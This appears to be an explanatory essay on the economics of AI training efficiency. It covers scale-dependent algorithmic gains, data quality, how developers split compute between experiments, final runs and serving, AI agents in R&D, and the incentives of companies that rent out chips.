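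That halving suggests the number is fragile. The LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extends the curve by about five orders of magnitude. The "frontier" is also a trend line through many notable models, and the largest runs used far more compute than the line shows. GPT-4, for example, probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. Turning off a single standard setting lowered the loss of one of the team's LSTMs from 6.5 to 5.9. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do.

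### One history, several rates of progress

If a method's value depends on the size of the training run, the measured gain in training efficiency depends on which older method is the reference and how much compute the comparison assumes. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, contrasts two ways of reading the first version of the MIT results. The table adds a third from the MIT paper.

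| Reference method | Training compute | Gain, 2017 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Growing with the frontier, to 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 21,400-fold |
| LSTM | Constant at 10^18 FLOP | 155-fold |
| Modern Transformer without mixture of experts | Any size | About 2-fold |

The first row works out at about 3.5-fold a year, and the second at about 1.9-fold. The methods are the same in both. The extra factor of 138 comes from using them in larger runs. Even the 155-fold gain consists mostly of the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which nobody can make twice. (The MIT paper's own discussion gives a lower figure for 10^18 FLOP, about 20-fold over roughly a decade.)

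The third row best matches a developer's position today, since every frontier developer already uses Transformers. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when measured against an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold from the first model onward.

That twofold advantage is disputed. Forethought points to two studies in which the benefit of mixture of experts grows with compute. The estimated gain is sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. These estimates are inconsistent in size, since the larger gain comes from the smaller run. But if the benefit does grow with compute, the MIT team was wrong to count it as independent of scale, and scale matters even more than they concluded.

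### Small trials can mislead in both directions

Comparing whole designs across a decade does little to help developers with weekly decisions, such as whether to adopt a particular modification. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested several modifications on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. It trained each model for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps it took to reach a given loss. A gain below 1 means the modification wastes compute.

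| Method | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two are versions of attention, the step in which a Transformer compares tokens, that need less computation. By the reported gains, both did much worse than the baseline in the smaller model and only slightly worse in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods become useful at scale. That is plausible, but neither beat the baseline, and the larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller one. The larger model's figures also look unreliable. Sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the baseline, 3.418 against 3.542, so its gain should be above 1 by the study's own definition.

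The first two rows get less attention in the study, but they would worry a developer just as much. Both methods helped less in the larger model. Combined with a third technique, they produced a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. A developer who had tested only the smaller model would have expected about twice the saving.

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, compared two standard methods in more than 1,200 training runs. Both methods measure whether an attempt at a task went better or worse than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well an attempt will go. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic and instead compares the scores of several attempts at the same task.

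A critic reduces the effect of luck, so PPO can learn from fewer attempts. But the critic costs compute to train, and its own errors can push the model in slightly the wrong direction. The study summarizes the trade-off with an approximate formula for how closely an update points in the ideal direction, where 1 is perfect:

closeness ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the batch size, the number of attempts behind each update. The noise, ν, matters less as B grows. The ceiling, c, reflects systematic error, which more attempts cannot remove. With made-up values of c = 0.8 and ν = 100 for PPO, and c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000 for GRPO, PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO 0.29 at 100 attempts. At 10,000 attempts, PPO scores 0.80 and GRPO 0.91. The two scores are equal at about 2,100 attempts.

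The training runs showed much the same pattern. For models that learned to work in a computer's command line, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO did as well as PPO and used 18 to 29% less compute. So the right choice would change from PPO to GRPO as a researcher's budget grew. On longer tasks, GRPO needed larger batches to overtake PPO. In a simulated pendulum task, it overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at a batch size of 4 when each attempt lasted 5 actions, and at 65,536 when each lasted 200.

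Only 96 of the runs used language models, and those had about 3 to 4 billion parameters. The command-line experiment ran each setting only once. The exact crossing points probably won't carry over to a frontier model, but there is little reason to expect a frontier model to have none.

Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Filtering training text may be one of them. Forethought cites a paper whose results suggest that filtering helps small runs, but that a developer with enough compute does best without it.

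### Did scale create the methods?

The MIT team explains this by arguing that scale creates much of the efficiency. The compute of frontier models grew about 4.2-fold a year, and each increase made the Transformer more valuable relative to earlier architectures. On this view, the gains come mostly from a few old ideas that produce larger gains each year, rather than from a steady flow of new ones. Scale also makes good ideas easier to recognize. Forethought argues that at the size of a 2026 run, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by an obvious margin.

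The cause might also run the other way. Developers were planning larger runs, so they had reason to look for methods that would work at that scale and to drop those that wouldn't. Economists call this directed technical change, in which research goes where a firm expects to spend. The corrected split between parameters and text fits this account well. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction came as late as 2022 because the mistake mattered little until runs became very large, and because finding it took a series of expensive runs. Once the mistake mattered, researchers found it fairly quickly.

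Both accounts predict that efficiency and compute rise together, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which is right. If scale creates efficiency, progress in methods would slow down if compute stopped growing. If research follows spending, researchers would instead turn to methods that work at a fixed size. They have had less reason to look for such methods until now, so the past would be a poor guide to how much they might find. Companies that are short of chips, such as China's DeepSeek, are the closest thing to a test.

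*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that progress in methods has historically depended on growing compute. But it also reports that the training time needed to reach the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer and the target loss was fixed, so neither the switch from LSTMs nor the growth of frontier runs can explain the fall. Because the measure is time, some of the fall may reflect better use of the chips rather than fewer FLOP. Even so, it is far larger than the small gains in the MIT ablations would suggest.

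### The case for data

Better data could explain part of that gap. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and the writer in Epoch AI's newsletter finds much of the case convincing. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improved about tenfold a year, which is that writer's best guess for the overall rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be around a million times as efficient as GPT-2. The two designs are not very different, but the training text has changed completely. Developers once used largely unsorted web pages. They now filter and rewrite their text, generate more with other models, and pay experts for material aimed at the tasks they care about. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data.

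Part of this saving appears only because the usual totals leave out the compute used for the models that generate synthetic data. However, some studies that try to exclude models trained on such data still find fast progress. The gains from ordinary web data seem modest. In one large comparison that the MIT team cites, most common datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although a tenfold gain was claimed for the best new one.

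Byrnes offers a rough breakdown of a concrete case. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for the original. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving consists of:

- 8-fold from better data
- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning methods
- 2.5-fold from software that uses the hardware better.

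Byrnes says these are guesses, but the order is reasonable. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on selected educational text, which is much closer to what the tests cover.

Whether scale or data looks more important depends partly on the measure. The 2024 estimate and the MIT experiments both use prediction error on text. Training on well-chosen science problems does little to improve a model's predictions of ordinary web pages, but it can greatly raise the model's score on a science test. So the scale-dependent methods probably explain a large part of the gains recorded up to 2023, which researchers measured by prediction error, while data probably explains more of the recent gains on benchmarks. According to the newsletter, models also kept improving during a year in which training compute hardly grew, which is easier to explain by data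 than by old methods working better at larger sizes.

The value of data can also depend on scale. In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a task it never solves, so a collection of hard practice problems may be worthless to a small model but very valuable to a large one.

### What the usual figures count

Byrnes thinks that the popular rates of progress combine several things that a developer should consider separately. He estimates that better core learning methods have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the corrected split of compute between model size and training data. Yet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years.

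Double counting might explain some of the difference. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and the share drops to 40% because the larger group is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring the share back to 60%, they may well report a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But anyone who calculates the growth in compute with the new chips running at 60% has already counted that gain. The work is necessary, but such gains can't compound forever, because no chip can exceed 100% of its theoretical speed.

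Byrnes has no experience of training language models and wrote the piece quickly, while Amodei sees Anthropic's internal figures. Amodei may also have meant that the rate had become so high only recently. Still, as Byrnes's objection shows, an outsider would need to ask whether any such claim includes improvements in data, hardware use or the cost of answers, and whether someone else is counting the same gain under another name.

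Davidson (2026), also of Forethought, objects in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* to the opposite conclusion, that scale makes all measured progress suspect. Davidson guesses that companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of the larger run, it could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5 times.

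So the growth of the training run inflates the result only slightly. Comparing successive years also avoids the problem of the distant reference method, because once both years' models are Transformers, the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM no longer affects the result. The bias becomes huge only when someone compares the newest models with a much older method. Davidson's numbers are only illustrations, and companies have not published the real ones, but this comparison is clearly the right one for a developer that wants to know what its recent research has achieved.

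### Paying to find out

The developer still can't tell from this which untested method to back. Davidson gives another invented example, in which mixture of experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. A team that tries the method only at 10^20 sees a 10% gain, which it could easily attribute to luck or careful tuning. The team has to test at several sizes to see that the advantage grows with scale. Runs of 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP add up to 1.1 × 10^24, or 11% of a full run at 10^25. Testing ten candidate methods this way would take more compute than the full run.

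Developers save money by dropping most candidate methods after small-scale tests. This is sensible when a method's benefit is the same at every size, but with a method like sparse attention, which made the small model worse, the developer may discard something that would have helped at full size. A developer with more chips can test more of the doubtful candidates at sizes large enough to give a clear answer. One with few chips has to rely on its researchers' judgement about which methods will improve with scale, or wait for somebody else to publish the results.

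## When does a better method pay more than more chips?

Trial runs and final training runs use the same chips, so a developer that uses chips to look for better methods has to make its final run smaller. How much smaller it should be depends on how quickly research raises training efficiency. A simple budget model gives an exact answer, but real budgets look very different from it.

### A budget with two uses

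Suppose a company has a fixed computing budget, B. It spends R on experiments and the rest, B − R, on the final run of its next model. Suppose also that training efficiency grows as a power of experiment compute, R^a. The exponent a measures how productive research is, since 1% more experiment compute raises efficiency by about a%. With k as a constant, effective compute is

E = k · R^a · (B − R)

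Moving one more unit of computing into research raises efficiency by a fraction a/R and shrinks the final run by a fraction 1/(B − R). The company should keep moving chips until these are equal, which happens when

R/B = a/(1 + a)

If a is 0.5, doubling experiment compute raises efficiency by 41%, and a third of the budget should go to research. If a is 2, doubling experiment compute quadruples efficiency, and two thirds of the budget should go to research.

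At the best split, the ratio of research spending to final-run spending equals a. So a company that spends $1 on experiments for every $4 on its final run should move chips into research if a is above 0.25, and out of research if it is below. The best share for research is the same whatever the size of the budget.

The company doesn't need to know a precisely. If a is 0.5, spending half the budget on research instead of a third reduces effective compute by only 8%, though spending 90% on research reduces it by 75%.

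### What developers actually spend

OpenAI seems to have done something close to that in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6% of the company's computing budget for research and development (R&D), which means everything else took 9.4 times as much. If OpenAI had been following the model, *a* would be 9.4, and doubling experiment compute would make training nearly 700 times as efficient. No research is that productive. OpenAI may have wasted a great deal of computing, but it is much more likely that the model leaves out much of what the company was buying.

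Uncertain accounting can't explain the gap. The spending figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. These listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research. The share of final runs would be about 8% if the cost were spread over three years, and about 12% if it all fell in one.

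The cost of the final runs is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, the cost comes to about $370 million, which would be most of the total for that year's final runs. Using the low end of all three ranges gives $130 million, and using the high end gives $1.2 billion.

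The makeup of R&D spending explains more. Some of it goes to synthetic data, which is an ingredient of the final run. Experiments also get fewer FLOP per dollar than final runs, because chips sit idle while researchers fix failed jobs or wait for the next one. If experiments get half as many, final runs accounted for about 18% of the FLOP. The formula also counts the benefit of research to only one run, though a good method improves every later model too.

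Anthropic found that safety work used 6% of its computing for AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and 12% of the portion that AI agents directed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). These figures don't separate experiments from final runs, so they can't test the model. A single week would be a poor test anyway, because a final run can last for months and the week might fall during one or between two.

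OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions in how they split computing between R&D and customers. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI spent nearly three quarters of its computing budget on R&D in 2024 but only about half in 2025. At Anthropic, training, research and internal use took at least 52% of computing costs in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later, according to figures from Tom's Hardware. Anthropic was turning customers away for lack of chips at the time, which suggests that it valued research highly. But the category includes employees' own use of Claude, which may account for some of the rise.

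### Time, luck and leaks

The model also assumes that research takes no time, but rivals keep improving while a company runs its experiments. Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) combines older Epoch AI estimates to estimate that effective compute at the frontier grows about 12-fold a year. At that rate, a method that delays a model by three months must make training 1.9 times as efficient for the company to keep its place. A one-month delay requires a 23% gain. More chips can also arrive late, but a company that already has them can start the training run now.

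Research can also fail. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of making training ten times as efficient and otherwise achieves nothing. It raises effective compute by 90% on average, but because ability grows roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, the project is worth only as much as a guaranteed 26% gain. A company that can afford ten independent projects of this kind has a 65% chance that at least one will work. A small company may be able to fund only one or two, so it has more reason to prefer methods that others have already shown to work.

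It can often get them free. Papers, rumours and departing employees spread ideas, and a rival can train on a model's outputs. Suppose a follower starts with knowledge that would have cost S to discover. Its best research budget falls to

R = (aB − S)/(1 + a)

With a = 0.5, a follower that gets free knowledge worth a quarter of its budget should spend a sixth of that budget on research instead of a third. If the free knowledge is worth half its budget, the follower should run no experiments. The leader also has less incentive to do research, because a rival can copy its methods but not its chips.

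In practice, followers still experiment a lot. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of R&D computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share fits the prediction that followers need less research, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But much of the difference comes from MiniMax's video models. Excluding them gives a share of about 12%, which is a lower bound because the calculation still counts the research behind those models. Epoch AI doubts that leaks could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power, partly because a follower that learns a method on the day of a rival's release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it.

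### When AI does the research

People have to design experiments, write the code and interpret the results, so a fuller formula for training efficiency would be k · L^b · R^a, where L is research labour and b measures how much it contributes. If L is a fixed, salaried staff, including it doesn't change the best division of chips between experiments and the final run.

AI agents change this because they also use the company's chips. The company now has to divide its computing budget between agents, experiments and the final run, and the best shares are in the ratio b : a : 1. If a and b are both 0.5, a quarter should go to agents, a quarter to experiments and half to the final run. Without agents, the final run would have got two thirds. More efficient or better agents produce more ideas with the same computing power, but the company still has to use a quarter of its budget to test them.

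AI has made some of this labour very cheap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a recurring test in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic also gave agents an open research problem, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They had worked at small scale, and their solution didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models. The company still needed larger, more expensive runs to find out whether the result held.

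Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% by August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. The Israeli newspaper Globes reports that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any task Anthropic examined.

So far, progress hasn't sped up as much as researchers' productivity has risen. In a July note, METR (2026) guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of R&D as a whole, because R&D also depends on computing. With experiment compute held constant, that implies a b of about 0.55 in the formula. Anthropic's employees later guessed that they had become 12 times as productive, which would make research about four times as fast, but METR's review of the company found that it was only about twice as fast. Either the employees were too optimistic or the shortage of computing for experiments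 holds research back more than the formula allows.

Agents could reduce the need for experiments if they became good at predicting which ones would fail. Testing a method at several sizes can take about 11% of the computing used in a full run, so testing 100 ideas would take as much as 11 full runs. If an agent correctly discarded 90 of them first, testing the rest would take about as much as one full run. Anthropic tested a related skill on 129 moments when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model suggested a better next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The company chose those moments because the humans had done badly, so the results don't show that Claude generally has better judgement than human researchers.

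### Serving can cost more than training

A developer that sells access to its model must also consider the cost of each answer. The earlier example model with 100 billion active parameters would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Processing 100 trillion tokens for users would take another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token.

A smaller model is cheaper to serve but has to train on more text to reach the same loss. The table compares three models with the same loss under two simplifying assumptions: the 100-billion-parameter model has the best split between parameters and text for its training budget, and the penalties for too few parameters and too little text both shrink with an exponent of 0.3.

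| Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Serving FLOP | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 50 billion | 48 trillion | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 25 billion | 224 trillion | 3.4 × 10^25 | 0.5 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |

The middle model takes 20% more computing to train than the largest, but 24% less in total once serving is included. Its total is lower whenever users need more than about 24 trillion tokens. Shrinking the model to 25 billion parameters is a mistake at this level of demand, because the extra training takes more computing than the company saves on serving. Below about 10 billion parameters, a model could not match the original loss however much text it was trained on.

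Serving also tends to use a smaller share of a chip's theoretical speed than training does. If serving's share were half of training's, each serving FLOP would take twice as much chip time as a training FLOP, and even the 25-billion-parameter model would be cheaper overall than the largest one.

An outsider who looked only at training would therefore think that the company had wasted computing on the 50-billion-parameter model.

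### A large model as a teacher

A model that is too expensive to serve may still be worth training, because the developer can distill some of its abilities into a smaller model and serve that instead. A model with 500 billion active parameters would use 10^26 FLOP to process 100 trillion tokens for users, but only a hundredth of that to write a trillion tokens of training text for the smaller model.

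Anthropic may have done this with Claude 3.5 Opus, which it announced for late 2024 and never released. SemiAnalysis reported that the model had finished training and performed well, and that Anthropic used it to write synthetic data and to score the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts. At the time, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Customers who could get most of the ability for a fifth of the price had little reason to buy the larger model.

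Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic's schedule for the model was slipping, at a time when all three leading developers were getting disappointing results from large training runs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* points out that both accounts could be true. If Claude 3.5 Opus had been dramatically better than Sonnet, Anthropic could have sold it at a high price, as OpenAI did when it charged $200 a month for its best version of o1. A large model that is only slightly better than a small one is a poor product, but it can still be useful for training smaller models.

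The three Sonnet versions had equal pretraining losses, which is consistent with Opus having acted as a teacher, because a teacher's data and scores would help after pretraining. But reinforcement learning without a larger teacher could have produced the same pattern, and Anthropic hasn't said how much Opus contributed.

### What is a small gain worth?

All of this assumes that more effective compute is worth having. Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* that it improves models very little. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each was clearly better than the last, but in most fields people would expect a clear improvement from 70 times the resources. In the 2020 scaling law, halving the loss takes about a millionfold increase in compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power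 of accuracy. Ord adds that better algorithms don't fix this, because they reduce the compute needed at every point on the curve by a constant factor and leave its slope unchanged.

The 20th power comes from a formula with no floor on the loss, though. If the reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.15, halving it would take about a hundredfold increase in compute, which is still a lot. Some methods also change the slope of the scaling curve, as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers seems to have done, but they are rare.

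The better reply, which Ord also gives, is that customers pay for completed tasks, not for lower loss. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. An improvement that looks small on a graph could therefore turn an unreliable assistant into one that a business trusts to handle its accounts unsupervised.

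A developer should compare the extra cost of a larger run with the extra money the better model will earn. If a tenfold larger run costs $1 billion instead of $100 million, and the model earns $5 billion instead of $3 billion after serving costs, the larger run is worth doing even if it lowers the loss only slightly. The same test applies to a better method, whose benefits also include any savings on serving costs.

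But those earnings depend on rivals. A model slightly ahead of the competition can win most of the customers for a certain kind of work, but it might earn very little if a rival matches it a month later. A small gain can therefore be extremely valuable to one company even when it is worth much less to the industry as a whole. Ord notes that if financial returns grew faster than spending, one would expect a few companies to each invest as much as they could.

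### Does efficiency reduce the demand for chips?

After DeepSeek matched Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute, Epoch AI argued that developers would want more chips, while many commentators predicted they would need fewer. Epoch AI gave two reasons. A better method raises the performance a developer can expect from a very large run, which makes the run more attractive. It also makes AI services cheaper, so customers use more of them. Economists call this kind of response a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox if total compute use rises above its old level.

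A more efficient training method should lead a developer to spend more on training chips if each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth more than the previous one, and less if it is worth less. At any given size of run, 1% more chips costs the same and adds 1% to effective compute whatever the method. But a better method starts the developer at a higher level of effective compute, where the next 1% may be worth more or less than it was lower down. For example, if one tenfold increase was worth $2 billion and the next is worth $5 billion, a more efficient developer should train on more chips. If the next is worth only $500 million, it should use fewer.

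Whether a more efficient method raises or lowers the computing needed to serve customers depends on how strongly they respond to price. Suppose a new method halves the computing needed per answer and the price falls by half. If customers then ask for 2.8 times as many answers, the developer needs 41% more computing than before, but if they ask for only 1.4 times as many, it needs 29% less. The total stays the same if demand exactly doubles. Epoch AI describes the same condition for the whole economy, where spending on AI computing rises as a share of the economy if AI readily replaces other things people pay for, especially human labour, and falls if people mostly use it alongside them.

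Spending has risen so far. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found in *The plunging price of thought* (2026) that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Over the same period developers bought far more chips, and OpenAI's computing bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). This shows that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but it doesn't prove that efficiency caused the rise, because investors were also putting much more money into AI and the models were gaining new uses.

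Conventional computing shows how the effect could reverse. The cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, and spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the American economy in 2000. That share then began to fall, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. If AI never became much more than a good chatbot, Epoch AI expects that spending on it would follow the same pattern, and halving the computing per answer would mostly reduce the number of chips that developers need. If AI could do most human jobs, spending could grow much more before reaching a limit, since wages make up about 60% of the American economy and computing hardware about 0.6%.

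The effect on spending also depends on the type of efficiency. DeepSeek's changes to its model's design should also help in the largest runs, which gives a leader a reason to train on more chips. Distillation mostly lets followers match what others have already achieved. It can make the leader's next run less profitable by bringing cheap competitors to market sooner, so a developer might respond to better distillation by spending less.

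## Does selling computing power change how a developer trains?

Better training methods can raise or lower demand for chips, and some companies that look for those methods also make money by renting out chips. Google trains the Gemini models and rents chips to Anthropic. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, trains the Grok models and rents chips to both Anthropic and Google. A reader might suspect that such companies train wastefully, or at least keep quiet about how to train cheaply.

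### Three businesses that "sell compute"

Nvidia earns the same from selling a chip whether the buyer uses it well or badly, and its sales depend on the whole industry's demand for computing power.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon own data centres and rent out time on the chips inside, by the hour or under multi-year contracts. A developer with more chips than it needs can do the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell their models' output by the token and rent most of their chips from cloud companies, so computing is a cost to them. A customer who pays $50 for a million tokens pays the same whether the model took 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP to train, and the developer keeps whatever it saves on training. Charging by the token gives the developer some reason to let models write long answers, but customers who compare the cost of a whole task will notice the extra expense.

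### Who rents to whom

Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini for business customers.

Anthropic is one of the industry's biggest renters of computing power. The table shows its five largest contracts with stated amounts, as Tom's Hardware reports them from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus.

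| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
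| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

By November, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had grown to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030, according to an amended prospectus described in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

SpaceX has quickly built a business renting out computing power. Its AI division took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports that most of this came from renting capacity to Anthropic, Google and a smaller developer, Reflection AI. One customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue, or about $5 billion in three months. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* says that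 Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, and that Google reportedly pays SpaceX around $920 million a month. Google also rents out computing power of its own.

In July 2026, Meta was planning a business that would sell access to AI models and possibly to raw computing capacity, according to The Straits Times' *Meta planning cloud business to sell AI computing power*. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told shareholders in May that the idea was "definitely on the table". Meta also rents capacity from Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave.

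### The case for suspicion

A company that rents out a million chips, all at $2.50 an hour, takes in about $22 billion a year. If it published a method that let its customers train equally good models with fewer chips, and they gave up just 5% of their capacity as a result, it would lose $1.1 billion a year. The same method might save it a few tens of millions of dollars on one of its own training runs. It would make more money by keeping the method secret. It would also benefit if customers kept believing that more capable models require ever more computing power, because they would then sign long contracts. Its own enormous training runs would help persuade them of this. A company that thought this way might also see little reason to pay researchers to look for efficient methods.

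This argument conflates searching for a more efficient training method, using it and publishing it. Only publishing it reduces how much computing power customers need. A developer that rents out chips can use the method privately to train with fewer chips, without reducing demand for the rest. So the incentive, however strong, gives the developer a reason to keep the method secret, but no reason to waste its own chips.

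The case for secrecy also has weaknesses. Publishing a more efficient method could lead customers to rent more chips overall, through the rebound effect. If demand fell instead, a company that rents out chips would lose only its own share of the drop, and its competitors would bear the rest.

### What a training run costs in lost rent

A training run on 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours. If the owner could have rented those chips out at $2.50 per chip-hour, it gives up $54 million in rent by training on them. With a method that needs half the chips, it could rent out the other half and earn $27 million.

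A developer that rents chips at $2.50 an hour spends $54 million on the full run and saves $27 million by halving the computing power it uses, the same amounts as for a developer that sells computing power. An economist would therefore expect both developers to value efficiency about equally, as long as both can find a use for the chips at the market price.

An extra $27 million would matter little to Meta, which expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. But frontier runs can use many more than 10,000 chips. With 200,000 chips over the same 90 days, a developer forgoes about $1.1 billion in revenue from selling computing power, and halving the run would free $540 million.

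The developer also has to pay for the research. Testing a method at several sizes can take about 11% of the computing of a full run, or about $6 million in the smaller example. If a successful method would halve the computing a run needs, the expected savings on the first run exceed the cost of the test when the chance of success is above 22%. If the developer can use the method in five runs of that size, a chance of about 4% is enough. Neither threshold depends on whether the developer owns or rents its computing power.

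Renting chips has also become more expensive. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, which would raise the price in the example from $2.50 to $3.25 and the lost rent from $54 million to $70 million. Some tenants appear to pay far more. In the original SpaceX deal, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for a data centre called Colossus 1, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and for part of a second data centre. Dividing the payments by the capacity of Colossus 1 alone gives $5.70 per H100-hour. The true price was lower because the deal also covered part of the second data centre, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium.

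A chip is worth more than its rent to a developer that is turning customers away. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or about $6.80 of revenue per dollar of serving costs. At that rate, $27 million worth of freed chips would bring in about $185 million, or about $150 million after partner fees and marketing. This is probably an overestimate, because the customers Anthropic was turning away may have been worth less than its average customer. But it is several times the rent, so a company that sells tokens and can't get enough chips probably has the strongest incentive to economize on training.

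A developer can gain less from renting out chips if the renter is a rival. If Google frees chips worth $27 million in rent and Anthropic uses them to take $10 million of profit from Gemini, Google gains only $17 million. This seems to be a real concern. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor and had been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needed. All three are also investors in Anthropic, so they get back a little of what they lose when it does well.

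### When the chips would stand idle

If nobody else would use the chips, there is no rent to lose. Halving the run then saves nothing.

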